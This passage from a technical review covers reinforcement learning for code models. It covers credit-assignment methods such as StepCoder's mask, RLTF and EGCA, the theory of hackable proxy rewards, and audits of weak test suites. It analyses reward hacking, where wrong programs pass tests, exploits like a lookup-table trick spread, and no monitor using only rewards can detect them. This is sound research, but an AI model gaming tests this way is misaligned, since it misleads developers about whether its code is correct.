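To illustrate the benefits of training, Dou and colleagues print a test problem that the original model failed and the StepCoder model solved. The task gives a list of integers and a target *d*, and asks for the length of the shortest unbroken stretch whose sum is at least *d*, or −1 if there is none. They show two tests, both using the list [1, 2, 3, 1, −5]. The correct answer is 2 for a target of 5, and 1 for a target of 1.

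The StepCoder model's program gives both answers. For each position in the list, it runs a binary search for the nearest end point where the sum reaches the target. Dou and colleagues praise its clear logic and quick search, and say it handles edge cases correctly.

The program is wrong. Binary search works here only if longer stretches never have smaller sums, and negative numbers break that rule. For the list [5, −5, 0] and a target of 5, the answer is 1, because the first number reaches the target on its own. Starting from that number, the program first tries a stretch of length two. Its sum is 0, which is too small, so the program then tries only longer stretches and never checks the 5 by itself. No stretch from the other starting positions reaches the target, so the program prints −1.

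This is a natural false positive. The model used a well-known technique that is correct for lists without negative numbers, and neither test exposed the mistake, even though both tests' lists contain a −5.

A mask would not have helped with this program. Both tests have a valid stretch, so the only line they don't execute is the one that prints −1 when there is none, and that line is correct. The fault is in the search, which runs many times in both tests. If the model had written this program during training with these two tests, the reward would still have reinforced the faulty search, because the mask would have excluded only the line that prints −1.

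### What the scores leave open

We can't tell from one printed example how many of the other solved problems have similar faults. But the example shows that the APPS+ scores count some wrong programs as correct, because the tests used for scoring are as weak as those used for rewards during training. If StepCoder and PPO produced false positives at the same rate, the comparison between them would still be roughly fair. But if StepCoder made the model better specifically at passing weak tests, its advantage would partly disappear under stronger ones.

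This matters most for the mask, because the mask deals with code that the training tests don't run. Two models that handle the tested cases equally well would get the same score on APPS+, even if they handle the untested cases very differently. Dou and colleagues didn't measure whether the mask made the unexecuted parts of programs correct more often. The higher scores suggest that the model learned the tested behaviour more efficiently, which is what reducing noise should achieve.

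A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same few unit tests per problem, one with the mask and one without, and then score both on held-out tests that run the branches the training tests missed. The larger test suites in APPS could have supplied these held-out tests, but someone would first have had to check them for errors.

A more practical limitation of the curriculum is that every training problem needs a reference solution. Competition problems usually have one, and Dou and colleagues removed those that didn't. Developers who have tests but no known solution, for example because nobody has solved the problem yet, can't build the partial programs the curriculum requires. They could still use the mask, which needs only the tests and a record of the code that ran.

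## Experiments with finer credit for long programs

StepCoder's mask doesn't identify which of the executed lines contains a mistake. Other methods are meant to penalize the mistake itself, or to keep scores that carry little information out of training. A few address the other problem StepCoder was designed to address, that long programs almost never succeed.

### Penalizing the line that crashed

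RLTF, from 2023, uses the error messages that Python produces. When a program crashes, Liu and colleagues add a penalty of −0.3 to the tokens of the line identified in the message, on top of the reward for the whole program. They multiply this penalty by the length of the program divided by the length of the line. In a program of 200 tokens, each token in a faulty line of 10 tokens gets 20 times the penalty, so the line carries as much total weight as the whole program would. If a program runs out of time or recurses too deeply, the error has no single location, so the extra penalty covers the whole program.

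Liu and colleagues trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, and tested it on 5,000 APPS problems. It solved 1.45% in a single attempt, compared with 1.30% for CodeRL. The line penalty accounts for little of this gain, since adding it to the whole-program reward raised the score only from 1.37% to 1.41%, or about two problems. It helped more with 1,000 attempts per problem, raising the share solved from 18.3% to 19.3%.

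The line that crashes isn't always the line with the mistake. Suppose program A from the median example set `n` to `len(s) + 1`. For the list [8], Python would then report an index error in the even-length line, and RLTF would penalize that line even though it is correct. A program that finishes with a wrong answer has no error line. Liu and colleagues found that RLTF was better at removing crashes than at correcting a program's logic. After training, fewer programs crashed, but more ran and failed a test.

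### Labelling every line

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRLCoder, a method that gives feedback on each line, whether or not the program crashes. A larger model rewrites reference solutions one line at a time, either to change what the line does (mutation) or to express the same thing differently (refactoring). PRLCoder then runs the altered program and labels the line positive if all tests pass and negative if any fails. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels to score each line that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning.

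They compared this with other rewards on 100 MBPP problems, using a version of CodeT5 with 770 million parameters. Like CodeRL, the earlier method PPOCoder rewards the whole program for its test results.

| Reward during training | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 80 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.0 | 60.3 |
| Test results for the whole program (PPOCoder) | 18.5 | 61.9 |
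| Reward model scoring the whole program | 20.1 | 57.9 |
| Reward model scoring each line (PRLCoder) | 18.7 | 63.8 |

The model trained with line rewards solved about two more problems than PPOCoder when given 80 attempts per problem, but it did no better with one attempt. The reward model was also inaccurate, correctly classifying 84% of the good lines in its test data but only 65% of the bad ones.

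The labels can't be more accurate than the tests that produce them. If the larger model changed the even-length line in program A to the one in program B, all three median tests would still pass, and the reward model would learn that B's indices are correct. Ye and colleagues had this problem with MBPP, where some mutated lines were wrong but passed every test, so they had to add tests before they could trust the labels.

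### Finding where a program first goes wrong

Kumar and colleagues look for the mistake in programs that run but fail a test. Their method, Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA), from March 2026, runs the program next to the reference solution and looks for the first point where the two disagree. It has five steps:

1. A second language model, the debugger, reads the reference solution and lists constraints on how a solution should work, such as which data structures it may use. The software adds these to the policy's prompt.
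2. The policy writes 16 programs, and the software sorts them. On average, about 8% crash or don't compile, 12% break a constraint or differ too much in structure from the reference solution, 45% pass, and 35% run but fail a test.
3. For each program in that last 35%, the software takes the first test input that fails and runs both programs on it. It splits the run into blocks, about 12 on average, and records the values of the variables after each block.
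4. The debugger compares the two records and picks the first block after which they differ.
5. The tokens in that block share the program's whole advantage, and all its other tokens get zero.

If the program has advantage *A* and the block has *m* tokens, each token in the block gets *A*/*m*. In a passing program of *T* tokens, each token gets *A*/*T*. The total is *A* in both cases.

Program E does not sort the list, and its first failing test is [3, 1, 2]. After the first line, the reference solution holds [1, 2, 3] and E still holds [3, 1, 2], so EGCA assigns the entire penalty to the line that should have sorted the list. StepCoder's mask would also penalize the three correct lines.

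Kumar and colleagues give a similar example of a program meant to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The program compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`, so it returns 4 instead of 3 for [1, 3, 3, 5]. The records first differ when the program compares the two 3s, and that comparison receives the whole penalty.

Another study used the same 6.7-billion-parameter starting model as StepCoder and trained it on APPS+. It also tested assigning the advantage to other parts of the program.

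| Where a failing program's advantage goes | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program (ordinary GRPO) | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| A random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| The last block where the records differ | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| The first block where they differ (EGCA) | 82.1 | 68.9 |

EGCA gained 3.1 percentage points over GRPO on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, and training took 18% longer. The methods rank as we'd expect if the location matters. But 3.1 points on HumanEval is about five problems, roughly one standard error, and Kumar and colleagues report a single score for each method. They also gave the constraints to EGCA but not to ordinary GRPO. The random-block variant is probably a fairer comparison, since it presumably kept the constraints, and EGCA beat it by 2.5 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP.

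EGCA's results depend heavily on the debugger. With a debugger of 1.5 billion parameters instead of seven billion, EGCA scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks. The policy still did far better on HumanEval than this small debugger, which scores 70.7% when it writes the code itself, and Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy isn't just absorbing the debugger's knowledge. However, the policy was already ahead before any training, with a score of 78.6%. They also found, more convincingly, that training the policy to imitate code written by the teacher model lowered its HumanEval score to 60.9%.

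EGCA's published formulas can also reinforce mistakes. The reward is the share of tests passed, so a failing program can score above its group's average. If one program in a group of 16 passes two of three tests and the others pass none, the mean reward is about 0.04 and the best program's advantage is about +0.63. EGCA gives all of that advantage to the first block that differs from the reference solution. That block probably contains the mistake, so training makes the mistake more likely. Ordinary GRPO would also reward the mistake, but would spread most of the reward over the correct code around it.

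### Weighting code by its call trace

A hard mask treats code that didn't run as irrelevant, which works badly for web pages because layout and styling affect what the user sees but never appear in a record of function calls. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a softer rule in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to write interactive pages, mostly small games. Instead of running unit tests, they had an AI agent try out each page in a browser for up to eight turns, while a language model judged each action and scored the page.

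When the judge marks an action as successful, the software looks up the *call stack*, the list of functions that were running at that moment. The innermost function has depth 0, the function that called it has depth 1, and so on. A token at depth *d* gets the weight

1 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵈ if the page's advantage is positive

1 − 0.5 × 0.9ᵈ if it is negative

Code outside these traces keeps a weight of 1. The software then divides all the weights by their average, so the page's mean advantage stays the same.

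Suppose half of a page's tokens are in innermost functions and the other half are in no trace. If the page did well, the traced tokens get 1.2 times its advantage and the untraced tokens get 0.8 times. If it did badly, the traced tokens get about 0.67 times the penalty and the untraced tokens get about 1.33 times. In both cases, StepCoder's mask would give zero weight to code that didn't run. The softer rule keeps training the layout code, but it also keeps most of the noise from code that has no effect, and it increases that noise on bad pages.

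Wang and colleagues trace only successful actions because the code responsible for a failure may be missing, as in program C.

Adding trace weights when training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, raised its score on a benchmark of 156 game requests from 70.3 to 75.3. Accuracy on ordinary web pages hardly changed (56.8% and 56.9%), though the training curves reached that level at about step 30 instead of step 70. The games' appearance improved as much as their functionality, even though the weights favor code behind successful actions. The gain may therefore have causes other than better credit. Also, a judge's scores are only indirect evidence about training on unit tests.

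### Unfinished programs and faulty steps

Newer models often reason at length before they write code, and developers limit how long a response can be. A response that reaches the limit usually fails the tests, even if it was heading toward a correct program. RLTF applied its extra penalty to the entire truncated program. A truncation mask instead sets the advantage to zero, so training ignores the response.

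Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that ignoring every truncated response made accuracy rise quickly and then drop. Their method, MicroCoder-GRPO, ignores only a random share of the responses that reached the length limit, aren't finished wrong answers and don't end in repeated text. This made training more stable.

On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% when trained with MicroCoder-GRPO and 36.3% when trained with either GRPO or DAPO. A smaller model scored 24.0% with MicroCoder-GRPO and 20.4% with DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with looser clipping and no KL penalty. MicroCoder-GRPO includes both of these changes, so its lead over DAPO comes from the mask and a different setting for the randomness of sampling.

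*SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) masks individual steps when training coding agents, which work through a task in many steps. These agents can summarize earlier parts of their work to save space. When a run succeeds, the mask withholds the reward from steps with invalid tool calls, repetitive text or poor summaries, such as those that remove more than 80% of the original text. When a run fails because the agent ran out of space without summarizing, the mask limits the penalty to the steps near the end, where the agent should have summarized.

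On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, reinforcement learning with these masks raised the share solved from 41.6% to 43.4% for a model with four billion parameters and from 58.8% to 60.2% for one with 30 billion. Gao and colleagues also changed how they average the loss across runs, so the masks may account for only part of the improvement.

Neither MicroCoder-GRPO nor SWE-MeM uses coverage to decide what to mask. MicroCoder-GRPO drops a whole response because its score is misleading, whereas StepCoder accepts the score and drops parts of the program. SWE-MeM applies fixed rules to steps the agent carried out, so a step that introduces a bug through valid tool calls keeps its full reward if the tests miss the bug.

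### Starting from part of a solution

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give models part of the reference solution during training, as StepCoder does. They reveal the same share throughout, whereas StepCoder gradually moves the starting point back. They train diffusion language models, which start from a blank sequence and fill in tokens in any order, so a hint can come from anywhere in the program. The models get no hints during evaluation.

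The table shows results for DiffuCoder, one of their two models, with the pass rate as the reward. They counted a problem as solved only if all three programs passed.

| Part of the reference solution revealed | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| First half | 68.9 | 61.7 | 15.0 |
| Half, in complete syntactic units | 67.5 | 59.4 | 16.2 |
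| Half, as random tokens | 54.5 | 52.3 | 14.7 |

The 15-point gain on HumanEval probably overstates the value of hints. When Ouyang and colleagues rewarded the same model just for producing output that contained code, it scored 65.2%, so the run without hints seems to have gone unusually badly. They tried another reward from Pylint, a tool that checks code for likely errors and poor style without running it. With that reward, revealing the first half lowered the HumanEval score from 67.1% to 61.8%. Hints in complete syntactic units raised the LiveCodeBench score with both rewards, but only by about one point.

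This work keeps StepCoder's partial solutions but drops its curriculum, which may limit the benefit, since the gradual move was essential for OpenAI's game-playing agent. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. It adjusts how much of a worked solution the model sees, and reports success on reasoning problems that neither imitation nor ordinary reinforcement learning could solve.

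Other developers change the problems or the number of attempts. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a teacher model to write easier versions of hard problems, which produced 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard problem. *DRIVE* (2025) adds a second training stage with many rollouts on each hard problem. In the earlier example with nine conditional statements, going from 16 to 64 rollouts would raise the chance of at least one correct program from 3% to about 12%. In DRIVE's experiments, more rollouts sped up learning, but the model still couldn't solve some problems. In one trial, it trained on a single hard problem for 60 steps without learning to solve it.

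### Wrong programs that pass

All of these methods could help the policy learn more from failing programs like E. They help much less with B, C and D, which pass the tests. RLTF finds no error line in them. EGCA would count B as correct and spread the reward over all its tokens, including those in the wrong even-length line. StepCoder's mask would at least leave that line out.

Some of the methods look at more than test results. EGCA gives no reward to a program that breaks a constraint, so it could catch D's lookup table if the debugger required sorting. But that constraint checks how a program works rather than whether its answers are right, so it would also reject a correct function that finds the median without sorting. Pylint can find an undefined name in lines that no test runs, but it would not flag B's wrong indices, because they are valid code.

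When the reward itself was at fault, researchers had to change what they checked. When Wang and colleagues used only the judge's scores as a reward, their games worked better but looked worse, and the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The judge's scores had not reflected the plainer design. The researchers brought the appearance score back up to 82.3 by comparing each page with a reference screenshot, before they added any trace weights. For unit tests, the equivalent is to test more behaviour, as Ye and colleagues did for their line labels. Liu and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2023 that programs passing the available tests might still be wrong, and suggested using language models to write more varied tests.

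## Theory: what happens when wrong programs are rewarded

Passing the tests is a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the *true reward*, which is correctness. When a test suite accepts a wrong program like B, the two rewards differ, and training optimizes the proxy.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

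proxy(π₁) < proxy(π₂) and true(π₁) > true(π₂)

where proxy(π) and true(π) are the average rewards that a policy earns. Moving from π₁ to π₂ would then raise the test score and make the programs worse.

The median tests are hackable. Switching from a policy that writes A half the time and E half the time to one that always writes B raises the pass rate from 50% to 100% but lowers the share of correct programs from 50% to zero. By the same comparison, any suite is hackable if it accepts a correct program and a wrong one and rejects at least one other program.

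The general result covers policies that choose actions at random, as language models do. Across all such policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action, and policies can mix good and bad actions in almost any proportion, so any disagreement between the two rewards reverses the order of some pair. The same problem arises among policies with nearly the best proxy score.

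With a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. For example, if each policy could write only one of the five median programs, the tests would fail to separate A from B, C and D, but they would never rank a wrong program above A. Adding a second task with a similar flaw is enough to make the tests hackable again. A policy that writes a false positive for both tasks would pass twice and outrank a policy that solves one task and fails the other, even though it solves neither.

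Accepting a single wrong program can make a suite hackable, so the definition of hackability doesn't distinguish a strong suite from a weak one. It also leaves open whether training would ever lead from the better policy to the worse one, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, which compares policies with a base policy, such as the model before training. A proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it can do worse on the true reward than the base policy. The median tests are also hackable by this definition, because always writing B earns a perfect score on them. Always writing A earns a perfect score too, so we need a model of training to find out which of the two it favors.

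### Why the sign of J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built such a model for GRPO on a single task. They treat each complete program as one choice among a few recurring types of solution, some right and some wrong. Two rates describe the tests: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct programs that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong programs that pass. Their difference is *Youden's index*:

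J = TPR − FPR

Perfect tests have a J of 1. Tests that accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones have a J of 0.7. If J is 0, passing is unrelated to correctness, and if J is negative, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones.

Let *w* be the share of wrong programs among those the policy writes, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO divides by σ, so the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Rad and colleagues derive this equation for how *w* changes over time:

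d*w*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × [*w*(1 − *w*)]²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of *w*(1 − *w*) appears because the policy learns the difference between right and wrong programs only if it writes both. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when its underlying score changes.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which *w* moves. *w* falls toward 0 when J is positive and rises toward 1 when J is negative. When J is exactly 0, *w* drifts randomly with no average movement. Rad and colleagues call this change in direction a phase transition.

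They summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors slow learning down but don't change where it ends. With a J of 0.5, training would need about twice as many steps as with perfect tests. (This is approximate, because errors also change σ.)

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, arrive at the same factor by a shorter route. If errors are random, then

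expected reward = J × correctness + FPR

where correctness is 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J.

The slogan has exceptions even within Rad and colleagues' theory. If the policy never writes a correct program, training has none to reinforce, and *w* stays at 1. A KL penalty toward the original model also stops *w* before it reaches 0, at the point where the penalty balances the reward. A weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the model's starting point, so with the penalty, errors affect the final result as well as the speed.

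### An experiment with injected errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then randomly reversed some of the verdicts, independently for each program. They used groups of eight programs and no KL penalty, with five training runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. The table gives the average share of 594 unseen problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved in one attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

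| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved clearly when J was positive, hardly changed at 0, and lost almost all its ability at −0.1. This supports the claim about direction. Training stopped while the curves were still far apart, so the results don't show whether all the settings with positive J would reach the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell. Developers also have limited budgets, and with the same number of steps, a J of 0.3 produced less than half the improvement that clean rewards did.

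False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, though the gap of 1.4 points is only about eight problems. The J/σ term in the equation may explain the difference. At the starting accuracy, and assuming all problems are equally hard, J/σ is about 3.0 with clean rewards, 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. When the tests accept 70% of wrong programs, about 74% of all programs pass, and most of the variation in rewards is unrelated to correctness.

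Rad and colleagues relate the gap to a different result, about how fast the last wrong programs disappear late in training. In their theory, *w* shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² without false negatives and 1/*t* with them. By that result, the setting with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse. A model that solves about 15% of problems is also far from that late stage.

Accuracy at J = −0.1 collapsed much faster than the equation suggests. It should have started falling at about a fifteenth of the speed at which it rises in clean training, but it fell by 12.6 points while clean training gained 8.0. Rad and colleagues suspect that responses grew longer as the model got worse and ran into the length limit. Those responses received no reward whether they were right or wrong, which would have lowered J further.

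### When the same wrong program always passes

In this experiment's setting with only false positives, a program like B would pass 70% of the time and A would always pass, so A earns more reward given enough samples. A real test suite normally gives B the same result every time, so more samples don't help distinguish it from A. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among programs that are equally right or wrong, it is independent of the task and the program, and systematic if it depends on some property of the program. The test suite's error on B is systematic, or repeatable.

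Suppose, as an illustration, that a policy writes a correct program A 60% of the time, a wrong program B that passes the tests 20% of the time, and a wrong program E that fails them 20% of the time. J, the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A and B earn the same reward, so nothing favors A for being correct, yet according to "rate, not fate" the wrong programs should disappear.

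As E becomes rarer, B makes up a growing share of the wrong programs, so the pass rate among wrong programs approaches 1 and J approaches 0. Rad and colleagues allow J to change during training, but their conclusion about where training ends requires J to stay above 0.

What happens to the ratio of A to B depends on the update rule. In *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of natural selection, each type grows at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward. If *a* and *b* are the shares of A and B, then

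d/d*t* log(*a*/*b*) = reward of A − reward of B = 0

The ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 1, so once E is gone, the policy writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and learning stops.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) note in *Wrong the Same Way* that the best possible policy under a KL penalty has the same property. The penalty keeps the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers at its original value, so B would remain a quarter of the programs that pass.

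Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without a penalty behave differently. In them, the score behind each type's probability changes in proportion to how often the policy writes that type. With a pass rate of *s* = *a* + *b*, this gives

d/d*t* log(*a*/*b*) = η × (*a* − *b*) × √((1 − *s*)/*s*)

The last factor is the advantage of a passing program. The more common of the two types increases its share relative to the other, because more of its programs receive that advantage. Rad and colleagues describe this for competing correct solutions, where the most common one eventually displaces the rest. The calculation is the same when one of the accepted solutions is wrong.

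| Share of E | A and B, replicator dynamics | J | A and B, GRPO equations | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% and 20% | 0.50 | 60% and 20% | 0.50 |
| 8% | 69% and 23% | 0.26 | 75% and 17% | 0.31 |
| 4% | 72% and 24% | 0.14 | 82% and 14% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 74% and 25% | 0.04 | 90% and 9% | 0.10 |

Under the GRPO equations, A eventually becomes dominant, but only because it was more common at the start. Progress also becomes very slow as more groups contain only passing programs. B falls to 1% only when E has fallen to about 0.01%.

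If we swap the starting shares, so that the policy writes A 20% of the time and B 60%, J is still positive, at 0.25, but B takes over. By the time E is down to 1%, the policy passes the tests 99% of the time but writes the correct program only 9% of the time. The share of correct programs falls from the first step. Rad and colleagues' equation for *w* gets even the direction of change wrong because it gives all wrong programs the same chance of passing, whereas B always passes and E never does.

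*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes repeatable errors directly and derives a condition for when wrong answers take up a growing share of the accepted ones. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a general name for training on automatic checks. In the median example, where each type has its own score, the condition is that B makes up more than half of the programs that pass.

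Because a real model uses the same parameters for all its programs, a smaller share of wrong programs among the accepted ones can be enough. An update that favors A over E might favor B even more, for instance if B is easier for the model to write. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with shared parameters, wrong answers began as 30% of the accepted ones and their share grew. Correctness rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When wrong answers began at 10%, correctness improved throughout the simulation. In a run with a small language model and a planted wrong hint, GRPO ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct.

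Developers can't detect this from the training record. In a different task, the correct answer for even-length lists could be whatever B computes. With the same three tests, the policy would write the same programs and earn the same rewards, but B would be right and A wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell such cases apart using only rewards, probabilities and gradients. A monitor needs some other information about correctness.

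### What the models assume away

These equations describe competition between types of program that the policy already writes, so they don't explain where a new exploit comes from. If the policy wrote program D once in ten thousand attempts, the GRPO equations would predict that D falls even further behind A because D is rare.

But D's trick of looking up the answers works on every task whose prompt contains them, and all tasks train the same parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen extend the theory to this case. Tasks that accept a trick make it more likely on all tasks, and tasks that reject it make it less likely. In the simplest version of their model, a trick spreads if the share of tasks that accept it is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. A trick that works on 30% of tasks could spread while the policy's pass rate is 20%, and die out once that rate rises above 30%.

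Researchers tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. A wrong answer that the checker accepted on only one of 64 problems became rarer, while one that it accepted on all 64 became much more common at some learning rates. But the researchers had taught the model the wrong answers beforehand, so it didn't have to discover them.

Real errors also vary between tasks. Cai and colleagues state that their formula assumes the same error rates for every task and answer, and that real checkers can violate this assumption. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same objection to studies that use random errors, since the errors in real test suites recur on particular tasks.

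An average J can hide this variation. Suppose nine tasks have a J of 0.6. The tenth has a wrong expected output, so its tests reject every correct program and accept half of the wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.5. Applied to each task separately, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the policy will improve on nine tasks and unlearn the tenth, even though the average J of 0.49 looks safe. In controlled training runs, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can slow learning, halt it early or destroy it, depending on their type.

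## Audits: how often test suites accept wrong programs

The theory in the previous section takes the tests' error rates as given. Researchers measure these rates by collecting programs that passed a test suite and checking their correctness another way, such as reading the code, running many more tests, or comparing each program's behaviour with the reference solution's.

Audits of test suites report figures that are not all comparable. Some report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which depends on the model as well as the tests. For example, suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. About 83% of the programs that pass are wrong if a weak model gets 1% of its programs right, but only about 3% are wrong if a stronger model gets 60% right. Other audits report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program, which grows with the skill and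 persistence of whoever is looking for one. Youden's index instead requires the share of wrong programs that pass, which most of the audits below don't provide.

### Reading accepted programs by hand

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early check of several datasets, including CodeContests, which DeepMind built for AlphaCode, its system for programming competitions. A model with one billion parameters attempted problems from each dataset. The researchers then picked 50 problems per dataset that the model had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each problem.

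| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These percentages are rough. With a sample of 50, the 60% for APPS has a margin of error of about 14 points. The model also made an unusually large number of attempts, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem, so a single wrong program that passed the tests by chance could make a hard problem count as solved. If a model usually succeeded on its first attempt, a much smaller share of its programs that passed the same tests would be wrong.

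To improve CodeContests, the developers made small changes to existing test inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also removed evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output. (This rule would have excluded StepCoder's sample problem, which has only one test.)

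After these changes, only two of the 50 accepted programs were wrong, though another 21 were correct but too slow. The competition website that supplied most of the tests doesn't display long ones in full, so the dataset lacked the large inputs that expose slow programs, and small changes to short inputs could hardly make up for their absence.

### Eighty times as many tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that automates the search for missing tests. EvalPlus asks ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem, then alters them to produce about 1,000 more. It runs the reference solution to get the correct outputs. For about half of the problems, the researchers also wrote rules that exclude invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the task requires a positive one.

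An expanded version of HumanEval raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3% in relative terms with one attempt per problem and up to 28.9% with 100 attempts. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger suite. ChatGPT had scored at least as well as two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, on the original tests, but scored below both on the larger suite.

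One of the wrong programs was ChatGPT's answer to a task that asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Python happened to return the elements in the right order for every original test, so the program passed even though the faulty line ran each time.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, including ten with wrong logic. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed this. A larger test suite built on the faulty solution would have required the same mistake and rejected correct programs, so the researchers rewrote all the reference solutions before building it.

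Even a carefully extended suite can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit of MBPP that looked at programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of these programs were wrong.

### How well coverage predicts false positives

Coverage and the *mutation score* are two candidate measures for finding weak test suites quickly, without auditing accepted programs. To compute the mutation score, a tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small error such as `<` changed to `<=`, and counts how many of these *mutants* fail at least one test.

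In the median task, adding the test `median([5, 5, 5, 5]) == 5` gives the suite full coverage of program A. The suite still accepts programs B and C, the same two honest mistakes as before, because it doesn't matter which elements they pick from a list of identical numbers. B is a mutant of A with one index changed, so a mutation score could reveal this gap even though the coverage figure doesn't.

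For EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of additional tests that would each match the full suite by a different criterion. One set had to run the same branches of the reference solution, another had to catch the same mutants, and a third had to catch the same wrong programs from other language models. Their published scores imply that the sets caught the following numbers of wrong programs, counting a program as wrong if it fails the full suite.

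| Criterion for adding tests to HumanEval | Tests per problem | GPT-4 (20 wrong) | ChatGPT (16 wrong) | StarCoder (8 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same branches | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catch the same mutants | 11 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Catch other models' wrong programs | 14 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| All three | 16 | 17 | 13 | 8 |

Tests chosen for branch coverage caught only about a fifth of the false positives. Tests chosen using mutants caught about twice as many for the two stronger models, with a suite of almost the same size. Tests chosen using real mistakes by models other than the one being scored caught the most by far, though some of that advantage came from using a few more tests per problem. Models evidently make many of the same mistakes, so past failures are a better guide to missing tests than either standard measure.

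Other results also show that tests can run code without catching its faults. According to *CodeAssay* (2026), the tests in ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, cover more than 98% of statements and branches but catch only 83.7% of mutants. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial at Meta in which engineers accepted many generated tests that added no line coverage but substantially raised the mutation score. One reason for the difference is that coverage doesn't measure what a test checks after running the code. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) cites earlier work in which the number and quality of a suite's checks predicted its effectiveness, but coverage did not.

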